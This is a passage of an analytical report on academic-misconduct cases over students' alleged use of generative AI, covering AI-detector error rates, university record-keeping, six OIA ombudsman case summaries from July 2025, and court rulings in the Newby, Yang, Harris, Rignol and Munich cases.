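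Being investigated is unpleasant enough to make giving up attractive. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) describes a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom said they had faced a misconduct investigation. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, half reported severe symptoms of depression, and only three were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress. Distress was worse when cases took longer. One student, whose case took about six weeks, moved back to the family home because of the anxiety.

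Curtis and White are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause. But their sample is very small, and the students were recalling how they had felt. The cases covered all kinds of misconduct, and some of the students had presumably broken the rules. Even so, accepting a penalty may be the quickest way out for a student in this state, whether or not she did anything wrong.

Online discussion shows a similar pattern. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) analysed 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in schools. Negative emotion was 13 percentage points more common in posts that mentioned detectors than in other posts, and in student forums the gap was 19 points. Only 204 of the posts came from student forums, and people who have just had a bad experience are more likely to write about it.

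Surveys can reach students who never complained. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense, a US nonprofit, about 10% of teenagers said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, Education Week reports. The figure was 20% for Black teenagers, 10% for Latino teenagers and 7% for white teenagers. Even a fairly accurate detector could produce the overall figure of 10%, because a 1% risk of a false flag per essay would affect about a tenth of honest students after ten or eleven essays. The teenagers' accounts are unverified, and a student who used AI might deny it.

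The racial gap could come from the software, from teachers who are quicker to suspect Black students, or from both. Of the teenagers who reported a wrong accusation, 79% said their work had gone through a detector and 27% said it had not. The percentages add up to more than 100, perhaps because some students were accused more than once. Teachers evidently made some of the accusations without using any software.

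### The records a university would need

Nine of the 24 Russell Group universities told The Times that they kept no figures on discipline for AI use. In Australia, the higher education regulator and the universities' national body told the ABC that they did not know which universities used AI detectors.

The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refused to provide a count of AI cases because finding them would have taken too long. The university had 1,473 confirmed misconduct cases over six academic years, all logged under one regulation that covered plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating. Staff would have had to open every file to identify the cases that involved AI. At ten minutes each, that came to 245.5 hours, far above the 18-hour limit for freedom of information requests. If officers had chosen a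 category from a menu when closing each case, the university would have avoided the problem with almost no extra work.

To measure its review of detector flags, a university would need to record more than the type of offence:

- the number of submissions it screened and every flag, including those that instructors dropped, with the score and the detector version;
- what each reviewer examined beyond the report, and how long the review took;
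- why each case ended, with separate codes for work that the reviewer judged honest, AI use that the course allowed, evidence that was too weak, and procedural faults;
- informal outcomes such as lower marks and rewritten essays;
- the dates of each step, the penalty, and the result and grounds of any appeal.

With these records, a university could see whether reviewers open version histories, whether some departments uphold every flag, and how long students wait. It still could not tell which findings were wrong, so to check reviewers' accuracy it would have to give them practice cases with known answers. Volunteers could write some essays themselves and others with AI, using a word processor that saves every version. Reviewers would receive the files and a detector report, but would not be told which essays used AI. The results would show how many honest students the reviewers clear and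 how many guilty ones they miss.

False flags for such a test are hard to collect if the detector is good. At a false positive rate of 1%, a university would need about 10,000 honest essays to get 100 false flags. Its archive from before ChatGPT might hold that many, but most of those essays would have no version history. An easier check is to have a second reviewer judge a random sample of real cases using the same evidence without the detector score and the instructor's letter. If the second reviewer often reaches a different result, the original reviewers may be relying on the score or the letter to decide cases that the other evidence doesn't settle.

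## What the student ombudsman found when it reopened cases

Students in England and Wales who have lost their university's internal appeal can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Its published case summaries describe how individual panels reasoned, which the number of cases alone doesn't show. But the OIA doesn't decide who wrote an essay, so an upheld complaint doesn't mean the student was innocent.

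### What the OIA decides

The OIA runs the student complaints scheme under the Higher Education Act 2004, and students can use it for free. The judge in *Gopikrishna v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* described its task as considering whether the university applied its regulations properly, followed its own procedures and reached a decision that was reasonable in all the circumstances. The Court of Appeal had taken the same approach in 2011 to a complaint that included disability discrimination. Lord Justice Mummery, whom the OIA quotes, said the OIA did not have to decide whether the student had suffered discrimination, only whether the university's decision was reasonable. By the same reasoning, the OIA doesn't have to decide whether a student used AI.

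The law also bars the OIA from ruling on "matters of academic judgment", a limit at issue in the plagiarism case *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*. Under *Disciplinary procedures*, part of the OIA's good practice guidance, whether a student bought an essay online is a question of fact, but deciding whether her working notes support her claim to have written it normally involves academic judgment. The OIA therefore can't tell a panel that a set of notes proves authorship, but it can find that the panel ignored the notes or gave no reasons for rejecting them.

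The guidance treats the interpretation of detection reports as academic judgment too. That suits text matching better than AI detection, since a historian's training doesn't help her interpret an AI score of 65%. In practice, the OIA has criticised a university for not considering the detector's limits, though if it applied the guidance strictly, it could hardly question how panels read AI scores.

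When the OIA finds that a disciplinary process was unfair, it usually recommends that the university set the outcome aside and repeat the process from the point where it went wrong. The OIA's *Annual Report 2025* stresses that the new process need not produce a different result. It names only one provider that failed to comply with recommendations made that year. In late 2025, students waited about three months after their university's final letter to complain, and the OIA took 81 days on average to handle a case. A student might therefore receive a recommendation almost six months after the final letter, and the new hearing would come after that.

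### Six summaries from July 2025

On 15 July 2025 the OIA published six anonymised summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. In the table, "Justified" means the OIA upheld the complaint.

| Case | What was flagged | What else the university had | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS072501, autistic student | An essay; the evidence included a detector report | Other essays, planning notes and a written statement | The panel withheld comparison essays, did not properly consider the notes and gave insufficient reasons | Justified; the university later found no misconduct |
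| CS072502, international student | Coursework with substantial AI text, according to Turnitin | A viva | The university shared no evidence beforehand, relied on the viva alone and gave inadequate reasons | Justified; the OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| CS072503, dissertation student | A dissertation; the OIA mentions no detector | An admission, viva answers, draft notes and later replies | The OIA found no fault | Not Justified |
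| CS072504, international student | An assignment with a high percentage of AI text, according to Turnitin | A full viva transcript and evidence of outside help | The panel misstated the viva; the university considered no drafts and overlooked possible detector bias | Partly Justified; the OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| CS072505, postgraduate | An essay with a high proportion of AI text, according to Turnitin, and false references | Earlier versions and the correct sources | The university did not show how it had considered the student's evidence | Settled; the university offered a fresh decision |
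| CS072506, MBA student | A marker's feedback, which the student ran through a detector | The marker's account, double marking and an external examiner's report | The OIA found no fault | Not Justified |

Four of the five misconduct cases involved a detector report, and in all four the university also had other evidence. A rule against using a score as the sole evidence would probably not have changed any of those four decisions. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) therefore gave an incomplete account when it presented the cases as a rebuke to universities that had relied too heavily on detection software.

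In *Catching the wrong students*, Brendal Aformeziem, a doctoral researcher at the University of Strathclyde, draws on these cases to call for joint guidance from the OIA and the Quality Assurance Agency, which works on academic standards. The guidance would make clear that a score alone cannot justify disciplinary action. That might help other students, but the four students in these cases also needed the university to handle the rest of the evidence properly.

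### Planning notes and missing comparison essays

In CS072501, a university suspected that an autistic student's essay contained large sections of AI-generated text. The student denied it and described their preparation, planning and notes. The student, who had anxiety and depression and had recently been bereaved, said they could not attend a hearing. The panel considered their written evidence, compared the essay with some of their other work and found misconduct. It gave the essay zero and capped any reassessment at a pass.

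The student appealed, questioning whether the detector was reliable. It had flagged one of their earlier essays, and that case had ended in agreement that they had not used AI. They argued that the software was biased against their writing style. The university rejected the appeal.

An earlier false flag should reduce the weight of a second flag against the same student, though one mistake doesn't prove bias. In the earlier illustration, 10% of students have a 5.5% chance of a false flag per honest essay and the rest have a 0.5% chance. A student with one known false flag has a 55% chance of belonging to the high-risk group, which raises the average risk on their next honest essay from 1% to about 3.25%. If 10% of essays are machine-written and the detector catches 80% of those, a new flag on this student's work is right about 73% of the time instead of 90%. AI use is still more likely than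 not, but the notes matter more in deciding the case.

The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied only on the detector, but it upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's points and evidence, including the planning. The student also had no fair chance to comment on the comparison because the university had not shared some of the evidence behind it. The panel had not given sufficient reasons for its finding or explained its choice of penalty.

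The comparison essays could have been useful evidence, but only the student knew how each one had been written. An earlier essay might have been on a familiar topic, or the student might have had more help with its structure. Without the student's reply, the panel could mistake an ordinary difference between two assignments for a sign that the student hadn't written one of them.

The student later told the OIA that the university had reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. Aformeziem concludes that the student had used no AI on either occasion, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The university may have found the notes convincing, or it may have decided that it could not prove the charge. Still, it reversed its finding on the same essay after the OIA told it what it had overlooked.

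### An admission that the student did not make

Case CS072504 began when Turnitin reported a high percentage of AI-generated content in an international student's assignment. The university held a viva and was not satisfied with the student's explanations. It then convened a panel, which considered a full transcript and found that the student had used AI material without acknowledgement and had colluded with another person. The student had to retake the module, with uncapped marks, and write a reflective essay on academic integrity. The university also said it would lower their overall degree mark by 10%.

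The university said the student had admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. In the transcript that the OIA read, the student said they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) reports that neither the transcript nor the panel's records contained any admission of using AI to paraphrase or of using unauthorised translation software.

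An apparent admission can do more damage than a false flag, because a panel that thinks the student has confessed has little reason to examine drafts or question the score. In this case, the reviewers made their own error, whether or not Turnitin was right about the assignment.

The OIA could identify the mistake because someone had kept a full transcript. In its general guidance, the OIA says universities do not normally need one, though it may help when a case is complex or the facts are seriously disputed. A viva about authorship often fits that description, so there is a good case for recording it. In its annual report, the OIA also says it has recommended that universities check automatically generated transcripts of important meetings.

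The university had said in its procedures that it would ask to see notes, draft plans and earlier versions of the work, but it considered no such material. The OIA found that the university had also not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native English speakers, a question that was relevant to this student. Researchers have found this problem in some detectors but not others. The OIA did not find that the score was wrong.

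The university had also failed to show what evidence led the panel to its conclusion about AI, and the OIA thought this could have made it harder for the student to appeal effectively.

The collusion finding was better supported. The student had consulted an external tutor and argued that the university misunderstood the tutor's role, but the evidence showed that another person had given more help than the proof-reading policy allowed. The OIA considered that finding reasonable. It recommended that the university consider the misconduct allegations afresh, specify the offences, share all the relevant information and accept a new statement from the student. The penalties had followed both findings, so if the university dropped the AI finding, it would have to decide what penalty the collusion alone deserved.

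### The other four cases

The student in CS072502 also faced a viva after a Turnitin flag. The university decided that they had shown neither a good understanding of the coursework nor that they had written it. It gave them zero and required them to resubmit. The student replied that a significant time had passed since they submitted the work. They had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The university dismissed the appeal, saying that "the grounds had not been met".

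The OIA found that the university had shared none of its evidence before the viva. It had also not invited the student to respond in writing or discuss the allegation in person, although its procedures required it to. The examiners had asked about the subject but did not let the student explain how they had worked on the assignment. Poor answers could therefore have meant either that the student had not written the coursework or that they had forgotten it. The appeal decision also showed no meaningful consideration of Grammarly. If Grammarly had reworded the text, Turnitin might have flagged the wording correctly even though the student had followed the rules.

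In CS072505, the university had stronger evidence than writing style alone because the essay contained false references. The postgraduate said they had probably recorded the references incorrectly because they had used so many sources. They supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university placed significant weight on the false references as a sign of AI use, failed the student on the module and capped any resit marks.

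A reviewer could have tested the student's explanation by comparing the false references with the sources the student supplied. A recording error would be plausible if a reference combined one source's author with another's title, but a reference that resembled none of the sources would be much harder to explain. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown how it had considered this evidence or why it found it unpersuasive, and invited the university to make an offer. The university acknowledged that its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider. The student accepted, so the OIA made no formal finding against the university.

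In CS072503, the misconduct case that the student lost, examiners had concerns about a dissertation. The student said in a viva that they had used AI to help write it, but they had not referenced the AI material or declared it on the required form. The OIA found that the university had considered a suitable range of evidence, including the student's draft notes and written and oral responses. The policy was clear, and the university had pointed it out to the student, including during an earlier misconduct case.

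The student complained that they had received no credit for being honest in the viva. The OIA's guidance lists admission at the earliest opportunity as a possible mitigating factor, but this student had already left the AI use off the form, and the OIA considered a mark of zero proportionate. The process in this case was adequate, but the case was easier to decide than the others because nobody disputed that the student had used AI.

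In CS072506, an MBA student complained that their dissertation feedback was too generic and said that a detector had identified part of it as AI-generated. The university replied that such tools were not conclusive and that markers used a standard template. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the staff member's account of the marking than to the detector's result. An accused student could fairly ask a panel to take their account of writing an essay just as seriously, although both the marker and the student have an interest in being believed.

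### Which conditions of meaningful review failed

Most of the failures were in how universities gathered, considered or shared information. In CS072504 the university did not consider drafts, and in CS072502 nobody asked how the student had worked. The universities in CS072501 and CS072502 withheld evidence from the students, so they could not hear the students' explanations of it.

In three cases, the university had useful information but either misused it or could not show it had used it. The student in CS072501 had described their planning, the student in CS072505 had supplied earlier versions, and the panel in CS072504 had the transcript but misreported it. A rule requiring universities to collect process evidence would not have been enough for these students.

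Overlooking the detector's possible weakness with non-native writers was a failure of competence. It may be part of a wider problem. In 2025 the OIA made 107 good practice recommendations across all kinds of complaint, and about a fifth concerned staff training, including how to test evidence, apply standards of proof and give clear reasons.

Problems with reviewers' authority seem to have arisen mainly on appeal. All five universities that accused a student rejected the student's appeal, including the four whose handling the OIA later criticised or questioned. The appeal staff in CS072502 may have lacked the power to reopen the finding, or may have had it and not used it. In CS072505, the student challenged only the penalty, so the appeal was not directly about who wrote the essay.

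The OIA does not report how long any panel spent on its case, so the summaries provide little evidence about the fourth condition, time. Rushed work could explain the overlooked notes and thin reasons, but so could a panel that had already made up its mind. In its guidance, the OIA says investigators and decision-makers should be "properly trained, resourced and supported", but it does not suggest how many hours a case needs.

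All four decisions the OIA criticised lacked adequate reasons. This pattern may arise partly because the OIA can see missing reasons in the file more easily than a mistaken judgment about authorship. It might well accept a finding against an honest student if the panel had recorded a careful, plausible explanation.

### What the OIA tells universities to do

The OIA's *Casework note*, published with the summaries, says the burden of proof is on the university. The university should tell the student in writing what it suspects they did wrong and why, and provide all the relevant evidence, including any detector report. It should consider whether it suspects the whole text or only part of it. If it uses a file's metadata, such as the recorded editing time, it should explain what it thinks the data show and let the student respond.

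The note addresses most of the faults in the six cases. In it, the OIA advises universities to identify the earlier work they use for comparison, allow for the time between an assignment and a viva, and ask students how they prepared the work. It also asks them to consider whether assumptions about AI use could be biased against the writing style of a disabled student or someone writing in a second language. The OIA adds that disability or language may have affected whether the student understood the rules.

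The OIA's *Academic misconduct*, a page of tips for universities, says the "more likely than not" standard is higher than "simply believing that something is likely to have happened". That wording is confusing, but in practice it means the panel must base its belief on evidence. Students may submit notes and drafts to support their case but do not have to, so a panel should not treat missing drafts as proof of misconduct.

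These safeguards may become more important. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that these procedures increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Cases CS072502 and CS072504 show that a university can have a viva and a formal procedure and still treat the student unfairly.

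### How many cases are like these?

The OIA received a record 4,234 complaints in 2025, of which about 5%, or roughly 210, concerned academic misconduct of any kind. It gives no separate figure for AI cases, but in its annual report it describes their number as "small but growing" and says AI has not been an area of rapid growth. Sheffield and Queen Mary alone penalised students in 168 suspected AI cases in 2023–24, so probably only a small share of AI findings reaches the OIA.

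The published cases are also not typical of the OIA's work. Of the five students accused of misconduct, three won at least part of their complaint and one settled. Across all academic misconduct complaints in 2025, the OIA decided that 61% were Not Justified, so at most 39% could have ended in the student's favour. The true share was probably lower because some students withdraw and some complaints are ineligible. Neither a "Justified" nor a "Not Justified" decision establishes whether the student committed misconduct.

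The OIA publishes summaries of only some of the complaints it reviews, according to its *Case summaries* page. Its page on AI lists only the July 2025 note and the summaries released with it, so there is no later series to compare them with. The six cases can show how review fails, but not how often. CS072504, for example, shows that a panel with a full transcript can still misreport what a student said.

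Like the universities' case counts, the summaries leave out flags that instructors dropped. They also leave out findings that students accepted, and the OIA suspects that students are less likely to complain when the penalty is light. Helen Megarry, the Independent Adjudicator, said in a statement that the OIA sees only "the tip of the iceberg".

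## Court rulings on students accused of using AI

Unlike an ombudsman, a court can annul a misconduct finding and order the university to erase it. But judges, like the OIA, mostly check whether the procedure was fair and the decision rational, and leave the university to decide who wrote the work.

### Newby: two reviewers and no clear decision

Orion Newby started at Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024. He is autistic and belonged to Bridges, Adelphi's support program for autistic students and others with similar conditions. In November he submitted an essay for a world history course after a Bridges tutor helped him with it. The essay was about Christianity and Islam, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). Turnitin's AI score for the essay was 100%, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero.

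Justice Marber (2026) recounts in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that Oelze met Newby on 20 November and reported him the same day to Michael Lacombe, the academic integrity officer. Newby denied that AI had written the essay but, according to Oelze's report, said he had used Grammarly, which can both correct a student's sentences and generate new ones. Newby sent Lacombe written objections and results from two other detectors his parents had tried, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own. Both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

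On 3 December Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze "has found you responsible". The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to consider the file and "make their own decision". Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. He suggested that Newby send a short reply saying he disagreed.

Two people nominally reviewed Turnitin's score before Adelphi found against Newby. Oelze thought he was making a referral, but Lacombe recorded it as a finding. An outsider who saw only the notice would have assumed that a professor had weighed the evidence and reached a decision.

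Newby appealed on 5 December, objecting that he had not received an impartial hearing or an adviser. Lacombe handled the appeal himself and rejected it two days later. He wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and that Oelze's evidence and reasoning "meet our standards of evidence". Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, or Adelphi would put a hold on his registration.

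He sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and some private institutions, including universities. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline. A judge will annul a decision only if it was arbitrary or the university did not substantially comply with its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on both grounds.

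She held that the finding had no valid basis because it rested on an accusation that Oelze's email "at a minimum" undermined. This part of the ruling is questionable. The passages Marber quotes from the email, which Newby's lawyers called a disavowal, concern how Lacombe's office had handled the report. Oelze did not write in them that he now believed Newby or had lost confidence in the score. The email is good evidence that nobody had properly decided the case, but weaker evidence that the accusation was wrong.

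Marber's findings about Adelphi's rules are easier to defend. Adelphi argued that only its Code of Academic Integrity applied, but Marber pointed out that its Code of Conduct covered student conduct in general and did not exempt plagiarism cases. Under that code, students were entitled to an adviser of their choice and a "meaningful opportunity to be heard", and the university had to base its findings on a preponderance of the relevant information. Newby had no adviser, and Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors. Because Lacombe also decided the appeal against his own determination, Marber concluded that Adelphi had not given Newby a meaningful appeal.

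She did not discuss the faculty group Lacombe had mentioned. If its members had written down what they read and why it persuaded them, Adelphi would have had a better answer to the claim that nobody had considered the case.

Marber annulled the finding, ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record and cancelled the penalty. She did not award Newby the tuition, fees and costs he had also asked for.

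### What Marber left undecided

Marber did not rule on whether AI had written the essay or on the accuracy of Turnitin's detector, though some accounts of the case suggest otherwise. The news article *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reported that the judge had cleared Newby of wrongdoing. The law firm Steptoe understated the decision by presenting it as a refusal to dismiss the lawsuit, when Marber had also granted Newby's petition. Plagiarism Today attributes Newby's success to a dispute about what happened rather than about what counts as a violation. Newby and Adelphi did disagree about what happened, but Marber settled the case without deciding that question.

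Adelphi said it had more evidence than the AI-detection score. According to Newsday, the university told the court that Oelze had graded thousands of papers in his ten years as a full-time professor and had also considered the essay's content. Newsday had earlier reported that Adelphi deemed the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them. The tutor worked in Adelphi's program and could have told Lacombe what help Newby had received and whether he had brought a draft. Marber's account does not mention an interview with the tutor.

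Her criticism of Adelphi for ignoring the other detectors should be read with caution, because a clean result means little if the detector misses most AI text, as ZeroGPT did in the 2023 test of research abstracts described earlier. But Adelphi had treated one detector's result as important evidence, so it should have explained why it gave no weight to two others. If other judges take the same view, accused students will have a reason to keep trying free detectors until one gives a clean result. A university could respond by asking how many detectors the student tried and explaining what is known about the detectors' error rates.

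Other judges do not have to follow Marber's reasoning, because the Supreme Court of Nassau County is a trial court despite its name. Adelphi said it was evaluating the decision, according to a news story reposted by the website Resource Assistance USA (2026).

### Yang: an expulsion after a full hearing

Haishan Yang lost after a far more thorough hearing. He was a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, which is public and so must provide due process. TechSpot reports that he took an eight-hour preliminary exam remotely from Morocco in August 2024. The rules allowed notes and books but banned AI.

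All four faculty graders suspected Yang of using AI, according to *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW. They found his answers unlike his previous writing and noticed ideas that his classes had not covered. They also compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing.

Yang denied using AI in a 35-page response. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the university's conduct office then let him choose either expulsion through informal resolution or a formal hearing. He chose the hearing, where an advocate from a student service represented him. Both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. According to McKenzie (2025), in *Haishan Yang vs. University of Minnesota*, a panel of five faculty members and students voted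 unanimously that he had used AI and expelled him. A vice provost rejected his appeal in January 2025. Yang also lost his student immigration status because of the expulsion.

### What part did GPTZero play?

Accounts conflict on the detector's role in Yang's case. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion article critical of the university, claims that the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero. Steptoe, contrasting the case with Newby's, implies that the Minnesota professors used no detector.

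The university presented GPTZero results at the hearing. According to a Minnesota Public Radio report quoted in The Cheat Sheet's *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use*, one exam answer scored 89% and another scored 19%. GPTZero classified a sample of Yang's work from two years earlier as human-written with high confidence. His advocate told the panel that the suspect question made up only 6.6% of the exam and that the other questions had scored below 30%, according to the Minnesota Daily.

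The panel admitted the score over Yang's objection, but Brown reports that it did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's work, repeated excuses, and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. Brown's account is better evidence than the opinion article or Steptoe's contrast because it describes the panel's own reasons. It cannot show whether the score influenced the panel members anyway, and people may find it hard to disregard a figure of 89% once they have seen it.

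The lower scores on Yang's other answers are evidence for both sides. Yang argued that detectors are unreliable for people who write in a second language. If GPTZero had misclassified his usual style as AI, it would probably have given high scores to his other answers and the older sample too. But checking several passages increases the chance that at least one honest passage will get a high score, so the university should not have considered the 89% score in isolation.

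### The graders' evidence

The panel set the score aside but still faced the problem of detection, because it relied on people to identify AI writing instead. In the experiments described earlier, teachers and admissions officers were only moderately good at this. The Minnesota graders had some advantages over them, since they knew the subject, had taught Yang and could compare the exam with his earlier work. But because the four graders discussed the exam, their judgments were not independent.

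One grader wrote that the similarities to ChatGPT's answer seemed "extremely unlikely to be coincidental", the Minnesota Daily reports. The university could have estimated how unlikely they were by comparing ChatGPT's answer with those of other candidates, since people who have read the same papers may give the same examples in similar words. The graders also pointed to an acronym that did not appear in the preparatory reading. This is stronger evidence, though Yang already had a doctorate in economics and might have seen the term elsewhere.

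At the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the comparison. The chair stopped the demonstration, saying that the committee "does not create new evidence", according to LCW. That was a reasonable way to keep the hearing orderly, but the test was relevant because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. If ten new answers had all contained the phrases in Yang's exam, the case against him would have been stronger. If only one had, he could have argued that the graders had found a chance match. The panel could have asked both sides to run the test under agreed conditions before the hearing.

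Minding the Campus raises another concern about the reviewers' competence. In rejecting Yang's appeal, the vice provost cited signs of AI use that the conduct office had published on its website. Staff told the article's author that the website had no presentation on catching AI, and one offered lists of words that AI overuses, taken from a blog and *Forbes*. The article is partisan and does not show that the panel used these lists. Anyone who relied on them would have needed to know how often honest doctoral students use the same words.

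The University of Minnesota now warns its faculty that detector scores are "far from conclusive" and can lead to false accusations (*What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors*, undated).

### Why Yang's claims failed

A federal judge dismissed Yang's lawsuit against several university employees on 31 October 2025. Yang claimed a violation of substantive due process, which protects people from arbitrary government action. LCW explains that he had to show bad faith or a substantial departure from accepted academic norms, but the judge found that the university had made a reasoned decision based on evidence. Yang also claimed that the procedure was unfair, but he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The judge also considered this claim premature because Yang had not exhausted his remedies under Minnesota law.

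According to LCW, the dismissal was without prejudice, which would let Yang sue again. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the substantive claim with prejudice, which would normally prevent him from bringing that claim again. Both reports could be right if the judge treated the two claims differently.

On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals also upheld the expulsion, in a separate case Yang had brought against the university. The judges concluded that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding. Brown reports that Yang had objected to time limits, interruptions and restrictions on his cross-examination. He also objected to several pieces of evidence, including the AI score and an earlier allegation that the university had dropped. These objections did not persuade the court that the university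 had broken its procedures. Yang also complained that he received a link to some of the ChatGPT evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the judges noted that he had known about the AI evidence for months.

The "substantial evidence" test lets judges uphold a finding without agreeing with it, even if they think another panel might reasonably have cleared the student. The Court of Appeals therefore did not decide for itself whether Yang had used AI, nor did it test whether the graders were as good at recognising AI writing as the panel believed.

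Yang also filed a privacy complaint, arguing that staff had unlawfully disclosed his data to ChatGPT and an external detector. The administrative law judge, McKenzie, dismissed it in May 2025 because Yang had cited no law that prohibited the university from using AI software to investigate misconduct, and because the exam answers in his exhibits did not identify him. She also noted that her tribunal had no power to review the discipline. A complaint might be more likely to succeed if staff had uploaded an essay with the student's name on it, since McKenzie relied partly on the answers being anonymous.

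### Harris v. Adams: a flag and a revision history

In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a student at Hingham High School, a public school in Massachusetts, sued over a history project about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin had flagged part of the script, but the school also had much better evidence of how the student produced the work. The teacher checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs, and that he had pasted in large blocks of text. The work also cited books that did not exist.

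The school gave the student failing marks for parts of the project and a Saturday detention. His parents did not deny that he had used AI, but argued mainly that the school's rules had not clearly prohibited it. They asked the court to order the school to change his grade and clear his record while the lawsuit continued. Federal magistrate judge Paul Levenson refused on 20 November 2024. He considered the parents unlikely to win because the school had reasonably concluded that copying AI text without attribution broke its honesty rules. He also thought the student had received enough notice and opportunity to respond for a penalty of this size.

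The human review in this case added a great deal of evidence to the flag. A short editing time alone could be innocent, because a student might paste in text written in another program. But he would then probably have the original file to show, and pasting would not explain the invented books. The teacher could also compare his editing time with how long other students had worked on the same assignment.

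The ruling provides little evidence of how courts treat false flags, because the student had used AI. It was also a preliminary decision about which side was likely to win. A case would be harder to decide if the student denied using AI and offered a plausible revision history.

### Rignol v. Yale: punished over a missing file

Yale University's case against Thierry Rignol also depended on a document's history, but the dispute was over whether he had handed it in. Rignol, an executive MBA student from France, took a four-hour final exam in spring 2024 that allowed books but banned internet use and AI tools. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit*, a teaching assistant flagged his exam, and none of the other 71, for possible AI use, partly because it was unusually long.

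A professor ran a Yale MBA student's exam through GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely to be AI-generated. Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline* excerpts a court ruling that quotes the professor's email to an administrator. He wrote that at least one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts, and asked her to refer the case to the school's Honor Committee. eDiscovery Today reports that the teaching team also doubted that anyone could write such a long and polished exam in four hours, but did not test this. They had 71 other exams for comparison, but an honest student who wrote unusually fast would also stand out.

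In August, Yale asked Rignol several times for the Microsoft Word file he had used to make his PDF. At the hearing on 8 November, he explained that he had none because he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file within about an hour of the hearing. The committee then asked him to return with his laptop, and he asked if he could come the following week. That evening, the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming" and suspended him for a year, without ruling on the AI allegation.

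Later that month the committee also found that he had violated the exam rules and gave him an F. Those rules banned AI, so this finding may well have been about AI use, but the suspension was for the other charge. *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) therefore simplifies the case when it says he was suspended for using AI.

Universities have a legitimate reason to penalise students who withhold evidence, because a guilty student could otherwise defeat an investigation by refusing to provide any files. But the penalty allows a university to suspend someone without deciding whether the original flag was correct. Yale might have avoided much of the dispute by asking for "the file in which you typed your answers, whatever program you used". Rignol could also have replied in August that he had used Pages, as a judge suggested at a later court hearing.

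Poets&Quants for Execs' *Denying Alleged AI Use, EMBA Student Sues Yale SOM Over Year-Long Suspension* reports that Rignol gave the committee academic papers by Yale scholars, some of them more than 30 years old. He alleges in his lawsuit that GPTZero assigned selections from them a "100% probability" of being AI-written. If so, GPTZero can be badly wrong about formal academic prose. Estimating how often from his examples would require knowing how many selections he tried before finding these. Controlled tests of GPTZero on older academic writing have found very few such errors.

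The suspended Yale EMBA student sued in February 2025. His claims include breach of contract and national-origin discrimination, and Yale argues that they are legally deficient, according to an article on the website of his lawyers, Nesenoff & Miltenberg (2025). He also alleges that administrators pressed him to confess falsely and that one dean suggested he could be deported, as Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* reports. No court has ruled on whether administrators did so.

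On 5 May 2025 Judge Sarah Russell refused to restore Rignol to good standing while his lawsuit against Yale continued. Mealey's reports that she found he had not shown an injury that such an order could prevent, because reinstatement would not exonerate him or stop the suspension from becoming known. She therefore did not need to decide whether he had used AI. In November she agreed to pause the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025). The case was still pending in August 2026, with 125 docket entries.

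### Courts in Germany and India

In November 2023 the Administrative Court of Munich accepted academics' judgment that an applicant had used AI to help write his essay, though he had received less procedure than Yang. The Technical University of Munich had excluded him from admission to a master's program because of the essay. Detection software had flagged it, and academics at the university also found it unusually polished and concise, and much better than the one he had submitted a year earlier. The court refused to order his provisional admission.

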